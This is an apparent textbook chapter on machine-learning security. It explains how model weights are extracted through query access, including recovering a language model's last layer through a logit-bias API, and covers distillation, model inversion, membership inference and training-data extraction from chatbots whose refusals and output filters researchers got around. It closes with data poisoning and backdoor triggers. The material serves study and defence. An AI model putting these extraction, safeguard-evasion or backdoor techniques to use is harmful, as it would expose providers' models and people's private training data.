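### Weights from kinks

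Researchers were asking whether a neural network's answers could determine it exactly well before these attacks. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) trace the question to Charles Fefferman, who proved in 1994 that the outputs of one common type of network determine its design and weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units. His proof assumes knowledge of the output for every possible input, but an attacker can make only a limited number of queries.

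The most successful attacks target networks built from ReLU units, which pass on only positive inputs. The output of such a network is made up of straight pieces, and its slope changes only where some unit switches on or off. Take a network with a single unit:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1).

Along the line x₂ = 0, the output stays at zero until x₁ reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily. Having found this kink, the attacker queries a small step δ to either side of it and computes

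f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x).

This is zero wherever the function is straight. In a larger network, the contributions of units that aren't switching therefore cancel out, leaving only that of the unit at the kink. In the example, a step of 0.01 in x₁ gives 0.06 and a step of 0.01 in x₂ gives 0.03, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. A step of 0.01 in both gives 0.03. It would give 0.09 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite.

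The attacker now knows that the weights are proportional to either (2, −1) or (−2, 1). To decide between them, the attacker has to work out on which side of the kink the unit is active. That is obvious here because the other side is flat, but in a large network the other units hide it. The overall scale doesn't matter, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving the weight on its output leaves the network's answers unchanged.

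Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs, treat these as the inputs to the second layer, and continue layer by layer. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that one kink may not reveal all of a unit's weights, because a weight has no effect near a kink where the previous-layer unit it connects to is off. The attacker then has to combine several kinks of the same unit to recover the missing weights.

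Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, copied a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters this way, in about 3 million queries and under an hour. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. Their method for finding the signs took exponentially longer as networks grew. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) addressed this problem, but according to *Navigating the Deep*, attacks still stalled at around the third layer, partly because they treated kinks from deeper layers as if they came from the layer under attack. That paper's attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units each.

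That attack assumes the attacker knows the network's design and sees its raw output scores. Two papers from September 2026 each drop one of these assumptions. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses only the winning label. Its method searches for places where the boundary between two labels bends, which happens where it crosses a kink. Copies of networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random-noise test inputs. Agreement on real images could be higher or lower. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers the design of convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image. The recovered weights are zero outside the patch, so the pattern of zeros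 shows the patches' size and spacing.

These networks are all tiny by commercial standards. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that such attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and don't apply to the larger 16-bit models it studies. The attacks need precision because the attacker compares answers to nearly identical inputs, and rounding can easily hide the difference.

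### The last layer of a language model

Language models are harder to copy because their inputs are tokens, which an attacker can't vary in small steps, and because they contain components that the kink methods can't handle. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided these problems by starting from the output and recovering only the last layer.

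For a prompt p, the earlier layers of a language model produce a list of h numbers, written g(p). The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p).

The model then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than h, the model's width. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 scores, so the scores can't vary independently.

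Suppose a model has width 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If g(p) is (a, b), the scores are (a, b, a + b). The third score is always the sum of the other two, so every possible answer lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. Three prompts might give these answers:

(1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 4).

The third answer equals 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, and an attacker can discover this without knowing W. The rank of the answers is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the width, and more prompts will never raise it because W has only two columns.

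In a real model, rounding keeps any answer from being an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of the collected answers, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. This gave the width to within one for five of six openly available models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

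The same answers also partly reveal W. In the example, the attacker can use the first two answers as the columns of a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 4). This matrix describes the same plane as W but has different entries. It equals W · G, where G has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1).

More queries can't remove this ambiguity. A second model could have W · G as its last layer and earlier layers that produce G⁻¹g(p) instead of g(p). Its scores would be

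W · G · G⁻¹ · g(p) = W · g(p),

exactly the same as the original's. Carlini and colleagues show that in common language models only some choices of G, such as rotations, can hide like this. In principle, then, an attacker could narrow G down further, but they have no efficient way to do it. For the smallest LLaMA, W contains 131 million numbers, about 2% of the model's parameters.

### Getting the scores out of an API

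The attack needs complete lists of scores, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned them. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant to steer the model toward or away from certain words.

An attacker can use this bias to push any four tokens into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. Each log-probability in an answer is the token's score, including any bias, minus the same constant, so differences between log-probabilities equal differences between scores. If adding 20 to a token's score puts its log-probability 17 above that of the originally most likely token, its true score is 3 below that token's. Repeating this four tokens at a time gives every token's score, apart from a shared constant that the attacker can set to zero.

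Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

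OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer matched the real one almost perfectly once the researchers corrected for G, and they deleted the data afterward. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Another group independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time, which suggests that secrecy wouldn't have protected anyone for long.

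A stolen last layer is of little direct use. It reveals the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its total size, and it might help with later attacks. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the computation there isn't linear. The result was notable because nobody had previously extracted any exact parameters from a commercial language model.

### Copies that only imitate

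Most people who want to copy a model don't need its exact parameters, because an imitation only has to do well on the inputs they care about. Unlike an exact copy, which gives the target's answer to every input, an imitation may be wrong on kinds of input that the attacker never tried. For example, if an attacker queries the toy classifier only at points where x₂ is zero, a copy with weights (2, 5) will match every answer. But at (0, 1), the copy gives a probability of 0.993 and the target gives 0.269.

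A rough imitation is enough for some attacks. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained substitute networks on a target's labels to find inputs that would fool the target. Tramèr and colleagues report that these substitutes agreed with their targets on only about 80% of test inputs, yet inputs that fooled the substitute usually fooled the target too. The training method resembled one that Tramèr and colleagues had used. The attacker trains a copy on the labels collected so far, finds the inputs the copy is least certain about, queries the target on them, and trains again. This uses queries efficiently because the copy is most likely to be wrong on those inputs.

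Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes its ordinary use in transferring what a large model has learned to a much smaller one. With language models, the developer collects prompts, records the stronger model's replies, and trains the new model to predict those replies token by token. The new model can have a different size and design, and its parameters needn't resemble the original's.

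### The dispute over distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

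The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to how the companies got access and what they took. According to the advisory, the companies sent requests through a gray market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They collected the models' written reasoning as well as their final answers.

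China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a spokesperson describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition.

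These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a technique can be neutral and widespread even when a particular use of it breaks a contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, for example, restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. Similarly, fooling a people-counting camera violates security in some buildings but not in others.

It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped. The advisory says it is the core of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic has separately blamed seven Chinese labs for campaigns against Claude, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how important the practice is to China's AI industry.

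Counting stolen tokens can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much worse the models would have been without them. The advisory's timeline is also questionable. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list of those American models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025.

### Making copying harder

The simplest defense is to return less information, for example by rounding the probabilities, but rounding helps little. If the toy classifier rounded to two decimal places, the attacker would still calculate weights of 1.99 and −0.99. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels.

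Returning only labels helps more. On linear classifiers, a precise copy then took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as with probabilities. An attacker who retrained a copy on the most uncertain points could still reach 99% agreement in about 827 queries, which may be few enough for someone trying to evade a fraud detector.

A provider can defend against the attack on language models by removing the bias feature or limiting it to banning tokens, but some customers use the feature legitimately. A milder option is to forbid using it in the same query as log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes the attack ten times as expensive, which by their figures would raise the cost of extracting the last layer of a GPT-3.5 model to between $20,000 and $80,000. A competitor could easily afford that. The provider can also disguise the width by adding extra columns to W and feeding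 them random noise. In one test, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 units wide instead of 768.

None of this does much against distillation. The copier needs only the text of the replies, and that is what the provider is selling.

Rate limits work best when copying takes many more queries than ordinary use. They can't protect a logistic classifier that an attacker can copy in 41 queries, since honest customers may send more than that. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries, so a limit there is more likely to stop an attacker without blocking honest customers. Carlini and colleagues consider limiting how many biased queries a user can make about any one prompt. But a limit based on the model's width would reveal that width, and an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. To prevent that, the provider would have to record and compare everyone's queries,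 which creates a privacy risk.

Providers can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and sharing information between companies to spot campaigns spread across several of them. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often defeated such detection systems. Distillation is probably harder to detect than an attack on the last layer, because a request to fix code looks the same whether the sender wants the code or a training example.

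The agencies also recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected copiers so that training on them is less useful. Honest customers whom a provider suspects by mistake could then get worse answers without being told. Copiers may be more likely than those customers to notice, because the advisory says they already check the quality of replies for signs of such countermeasures.

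## Recovering private data from a model

A model's parameters come from its training data, so someone who can query the model may be able to learn about that data. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) showed this with face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. From a person's name and a trained network, they produced a picture that strangers could often match to a photograph of that person.

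### Rebuilding a face

Fredrikson and colleagues trained three networks on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. A network took in about 10,300 pixel values and output a probability for each name. To rebuild the face of person t, the attacker solved this problem:

choose x to minimize 1 − f_t(x; θ), with θ fixed and every pixel between 0 and 1,

where f_t is the probability the network gives to t's name. This is the input search behind targeted adversarial examples, except that it started from a blank image and didn't have to stay close to any photograph.

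Computing the gradient requires white-box access. An attacker who sees only the probabilities has to estimate the gradient pixel by pixel, as in other black-box attacks. The attack with estimated gradients took about a minute in total for the simplest network, but Fredrikson and colleagues calculated that it would take 50 to 80 days for either of the others.

They then showed each rebuilt face to online workers alongside five photographs and asked which person it showed, if any. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the target was among the five. Random guessing would be right about one time in six. The two more accurate networks produced much blurrier faces, though workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

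The search may recover an average of someone's photographs rather than any one of them. In the simplest network, which has one weight per pixel for each name, every training step adds error times input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, a person's final weights are a weighted sum of their own photographs minus a weighted sum of everyone else's. Suppose two photographs of a person each have only two pixels, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4), and count equally in the sum. They add up to (1.6, 0.6), but so do two copies of their average, (0.8, 0.3). The search can't recover the original pair because the weights don't show which pair the network trained on.

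*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes inversion as recovering aggregate details of a class rather than individual training examples. Inverting a classifier of cats and dogs would give only a generic dog, but when each class is a single person, even an average face is a privacy problem. The workers' test couldn't distinguish an average face from a training example, because it measured whether people could recognize the target, and a good likeness would pass as easily as a copied photograph.

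*The Secret Revealer* (2020) described earlier attempts to invert neural networks as unconvincing and reported a high success rate on deep networks. Its method trains an image generator on public photographs and searches only among the faces the generator can produce. This keeps the result realistic, but some of the detail comes from the public faces rather than the private ones.

Inversion can also fill in a missing answer in someone's record. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a decision tree trained on survey answers, including whether respondents had cheated on a partner. The attacker knew a respondent's other answers, tried both possible values for the missing one, and kept the value that best fitted the counts published with the tree. Everyone the attack identified as having admitted to cheating had done so, but it found only 21% of those who had. The attack was much less precise for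 people whose answers weren't in the training data, so taking part in the survey put respondents at risk.

### Was this record in the training data?

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) studies the more basic question of whether an attacker with a record and black-box access to a model can tell if the record was in the training data. The attacker learns only yes or no, but even that can do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

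In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that any record with a low loss was in the training data, because training lowers the loss on that data. But a model may also have a low loss on a clear photograph of a horse that it never trained on, because the photograph is easy.

Carlini and colleagues solve this by asking how models treat the same record when they have trained on it and when they haven't. Let Q_in be the distribution of models that result from training on random datasets containing the record, and Q_out the distribution without it. For a target model f, the attacker computes the likelihood ratio

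Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

and says yes if it is above a threshold. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test catches more members at the same rate of false alarms. To see why, think of the attacker as choosing which outcomes to treat as a yes. Each outcome adds its probability under Q_in to the true positives and its probability under Q_out to the false positives. With a fixed allowance of false positives, the attacker gets the most true positives by taking the outcomes with the highest ratios first.

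Nobody can calculate these probabilities for an entire network, so Carlini and colleagues use a single number, the network's confidence p in the record's correct label. They convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker trains a few hundred "shadow" models, half with the record and half without, and measures the mean and spread of the log-odds in each half. The attacker can reuse these models for many records, because each one is trained on a different random half of the data.

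The following example compares two photographs. The numbers are invented, and all the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Ordinary photograph | Unusual photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds, shadow models trained without it | 5 | 0 |
| Mean log-odds, shadow models trained with it | 5.5 | 4 |
| Log-odds from the target model | 5 | 3.5 |
| Loss of the target model | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 0.88 | 403 |

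The loss attack would choose the ordinary photograph because it has the lower loss. But a model that had not trained on that photograph would typically give it the same log-odds of 5 that the target does. For the unusual photograph, the target's log-odds of 3.5 are close to the mean for models trained on it and far from the mean for models that were not. The likelihood ratio is e^((3.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e⁶, or about 403.

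To keep false alarms on the unusual photograph down to 0.1%, the attacker concludes that the model trained on it only when the log-odds are above 3.09. If the model had trained on the photograph, this rule would detect that 82% of the time. At the same false-alarm rate, the detection rate for the ordinary photograph would be only 0.5%. The people most at risk are therefore those whose records a model wouldn't handle well unless it had trained on them.

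### Why false alarms matter most

Earlier researchers mostly reported an attack's accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues object that this hides important differences between attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy.

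"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends measuring an attack's true-positive rate, the share of training-set members it catches, at a very low false-positive rate. The loss attack looks much worse by this measure in the paper's tests on two sets of photographs and a set of Wikipedia text.

| Data | Attack | Accuracy on an even mix | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
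| CIFAR-10 | Loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Likelihood ratio | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 | Loss | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| WikiText-103 | Likelihood ratio | 65.6% | 1.4% |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high when few of the people checked are in the training data. Suppose an attacker checks a million people, 1,000 of whom are in the data, and the attack works as well as it did on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker correctly identifies 84 people as members and wrongly identifies 999. At 0.001%, the attack detects 2.2% of members, so the attacker correctly identifies 22 people and wrongly identifies about 10.

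*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard the likelihood-ratio attack as the best black-box method at extremely low false-positive rates. The attack requires the target model's confidence values and enough similar data to train shadow models. A shadow model for CIFAR-10 takes six minutes to train, but a large language model can take months.

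### Membership in language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested membership inference on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 shadow models in each attack. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random member of the training set scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

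Under typical training conditions, with a single pass through the data, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating the data made the attack easier. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

Some earlier papers reported scores of about 0.8 for large language models. They treated text from before a model's training cutoff as members of the training set and later text as non-members, so an attack could score well just by telling old text from new.

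Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the attack identified text that could be extracted from the model. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest attack scores, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken around 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training on a text can therefore slightly change how a model responds to it while leaving the model very unlikely to repeat it.

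### Text that models repeat

Memorization means that a model has stored a piece of its training data in its parameters, and extraction means getting the model to output it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They then checked 1,800 passages that showed signs of memorization, such as a low loss on text that an ordinary compression program couldn't shrink much. Of these, 604 contained text copied from the training data, including some people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

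Chatbots seemed safer because developers train them to answer a user instead of continuing a text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found a repetitive request that made ChatGPT drop this behavior, and they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data for about $200. OpenAI hadn't published that data, so Nasr's team counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text the model had probably trained on (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The longest was just over 4,000 characters.

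The usual test on an open model takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate how likely that is:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1 to 50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1 to 51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1 to 99).

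One run of the model on the full passage gives the probability of each of the 50 correct tokens. Multiplying these gives p, the chance that the model generates all 50, without generating thousands of samples. This chance is usually tiny. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

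The test covered the whole length of 200 books and was run on 14 models. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the full collection of nearly 200,000 books, but effectively all of *1984*. Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter novel and 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author sued Meta over AI training. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

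Researchers use these published books because they can compare the model's output with a known text. The same process could expose a private email if a model had memorized it.

An exact-match test would miss a passage that a model reliably reproduces with one comma missing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore estimates the chance that a model produces any close copy.

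### Telling memory from a good guess

A capable model can sometimes complete a sentence it has never seen. To check for this, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, far under their cut-off of 0.1%.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this kind of check into a statistical test. They choose N control texts that resemble the suspected training text but that the model can't have trained on, such as newer Wikipedia articles, and give every text the same score for how easily the model produces it. For a suspected text they compute

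(1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If none of 999 controls scores as high, the result is 0.001, which means that a text from outside the training data would score that high at most one time in a thousand, provided it is comparable to the controls. The controls serve the same purpose as shadow models trained without a record, because they show what the model can do without memorization.

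Reproducing a short passage often doesn't show that a model memorized it. OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, exactly reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on, but also for 1.84% of control passages it had not trained on. So about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction.

Searching for a prompt that produces a given text can also wrongly suggest that the model memorized the text. An earlier method treated finding a short prompt of this kind as a sign of memorization. On Llama 2, it found one for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. With enough freedom over the input, an attacker can get a model to produce text it never learned.

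For 50-token passages from books, the test's probability thresholds can be as low as 10⁻²⁷, so researchers can show that a model has memorized a passage even if nobody could get the model to output it by repeated sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose calling memorized text extractable only if it is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries.

These standards matter in court. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in the two American copyright cases decided by January 2026 both noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that some plaintiffs have since considered citing, reported that commercial models, once fine-tuned, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and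 copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid. It counts matches as short as five words, although the accepted minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools matches over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed plot summaries that could give away some of the wording.

Cooper agrees that the paper also found genuine copies hundreds of words long, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly uncover a lot of memorized text. Fine-tuning differs from the usual reveal attack because the attacker changes θ to bring out what the model memorized in earlier training.

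### Books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They asked each model to continue the opening of a book, then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers got around their safeguards. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

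| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorized more. The researchers recovered much less text from most of the other books, usually 10% or less, and none from a novel published in July 2025. Developers have since replaced all four models, but the experiment shows that people can extract whole books from a chatbot despite its safeguards.

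### Differential privacy

The defenses so far try to stop a model from revealing what it has memorized. Differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one record in the first place. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomized training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set M of possible models,

Pr[A(D) is in M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) is in M] + δ.

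A small ε means that adding or removing one record barely changes which models training is likely to produce. δ allows a very small chance that the bound fails.

The formula directly limits membership inference. Let M be all the models for which an attacker would say yes to some record. The left side is then the true-positive rate and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

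Differential privacy with a negligible δ limits an attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 2, any attack with 0.1% false positives can identify at most 0.74% of training-set members. Without this protection, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% on CIFAR-10 at the same false-positive rate. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing at this false-positive rate.

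To train a network this way, the trainer computes a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient longer than a set length, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. Each record can then change the total only slightly, and the noise hides most of that change. Randomized smoothing relies on similar reasoning.

The noise also hides some of what the model is supposed to learn. Google measured this effect with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that it trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in September 2025. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from the training data. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, which is a large disadvantage for a developer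 trying to compete with current models.

The guarantee also weakens when the same information appears in several sequences. For k copies, the factor e^ε grows to e^(kε). With ε = 2 and ten copies of someone's phone number, the factor is about 485 million, which is too large for the guarantee to offer meaningful protection.

### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Removing repeated text from the training data has much smaller drawbacks. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists duplication among the factors known to make memorization more likely, and cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained without duplicates produced memorized text about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy.

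Unlike differential privacy, deduplication guarantees nothing about any particular record, and an unusual record may stand out even if it appears only once. Deduplication also misses some repetition, because a famous passage can appear in thousands of otherwise different documents. Cooper and colleagues found that models from several companies had memorized the same well-known passages from *Beloved*, which are all over the internet. Developers still have little reason not to remove duplicates, and doing so also makes differential privacy more useful, since its guarantee is strongest for text that appears once.

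An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it and blocks text that matches protected material. A developer can add one to a finished model, and because it doesn't affect training, it doesn't make the model less accurate. But the memorized text is still in the parameters, and the filter has to catch it in every form. Ahmed and colleagues encountered a filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro that was meant to block copyrighted text, and still recovered most of the Harry Potter novel by changing how they queried the model. Private data is harder to filter than copyrighted text because the developer first needs a list of what is private. A filter also can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

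## Training data planted to change what a model learns

Nearly all the attacks described so far leave the target's parameters unchanged. A poisoner plants examples in the training data so that the victim's own training changes the parameters, as in machine teaching.

### A search with a training run inside it

In the poisoning problem described earlier, the attacker chooses D′ in S(D) to maximize U(A(D′)). In principle, they have to run the training algorithm A again for every D′ they try.

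A single planted example can change how a simple learner classifies a number. Suppose the learner sorts numbers into two classes by placing a threshold midway between the class means. The training data are 1, 2 and 3 for class A and 7, 8 and 9 for class B, so the means are 2 and 8 and the threshold is 5. An attacker who wants the learner to put 6 in class A can add one point at 11 labeled A. This raises A's mean to 4.25 and the threshold to 6.125, so the learner now puts 6 in class A.

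Adding one A at position v puts the threshold at 4.75 + v/8, so v must be above 10 to move the threshold past 6. If the trainer rejects all values above 10, one point can move the threshold only as far as 6. But two points at 8 raise A's mean to 4.4 and the threshold to 6.2. The check doubles the number of examples the attacker needs, but it also leads the attacker to use a value that already occurs in the honest data under the other label.

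More honest data makes this learner harder to poison. With 3,000 honest examples of A averaging 2, the attacker would need 858 points at 11 instead of one, because the planted points have to make up more than two-ninths of class A however large the dataset is. Researchers long assumed that poisoning a language model also required a certain share of its training data.

### Differentiating through training

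The formula 4.75 + v/8 gives the attacker a gradient, since the threshold moves by 1/8 for each unit of v. Most learners have no such formula, but the attacker can often find the gradient without one. At the end of training, the gradient of the total training loss L with respect to θ is zero. If a planted value v moves slightly, θ has to move with it to keep that gradient at zero, which gives

dθ/dv = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂v.

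In the example, A's mean m minimizes ½Σ(m − aᵢ)². With four examples, the second derivative with respect to m is 4 and the mixed derivative with respect to m and v is −1, so m moves by 1/4 for each unit increase in v. The threshold moves half as far, by 1/8, as before.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this idea on a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side affect the boundary. The others are in reserve, and removing one would change nothing. Biggio and colleagues computed the gradient from the properties of the optimal solution. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* sets out the steps:

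1. Copy an example from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Compute how the error on separate validation data changes as this point moves, assuming that no example switches between the groups that matter and the reserve.
3. Move the point a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the error.
4. Solve for the new classifier and repeat until the error stops changing.

If the point starts too close to the boundary, it may end up in reserve, where the search stalls. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a single planted point raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker needed full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data.

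For a neural network with a million parameters, the matrix ∂²L/∂θ² has a trillion entries, and training seldom ends at an exact minimum, so later attacks use approximations. Influence functions estimate the matrix's effect without writing it out. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) simulates only a few training steps and back-propagates through them. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) looks for examples whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's goal, so that a training step that fits the data also advances that goal. In many attacks on language models, the attacker skips this calculation, writes examples of the desired behavior, and relies on training to make the model reproduce it.

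### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that planted training data can make a model misclassify later inputs that contain a mark the attacker chose. Some of its training images showed stop signs with a small sticker, such as a yellow square, but were labeled as speed limit signs. The trained network still classified ordinary signs well, but it classified more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. The sticker is called a trigger, and the model's hidden response to it is called a backdoor.

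The stop-sign stickers in the earlier physical attack needed a carefully computed pattern because the network's weights were fixed. With planted training data, the choice of trigger pattern hardly matters, because training teaches the network to respond to it. The trainer is unlikely to notice this response, since ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

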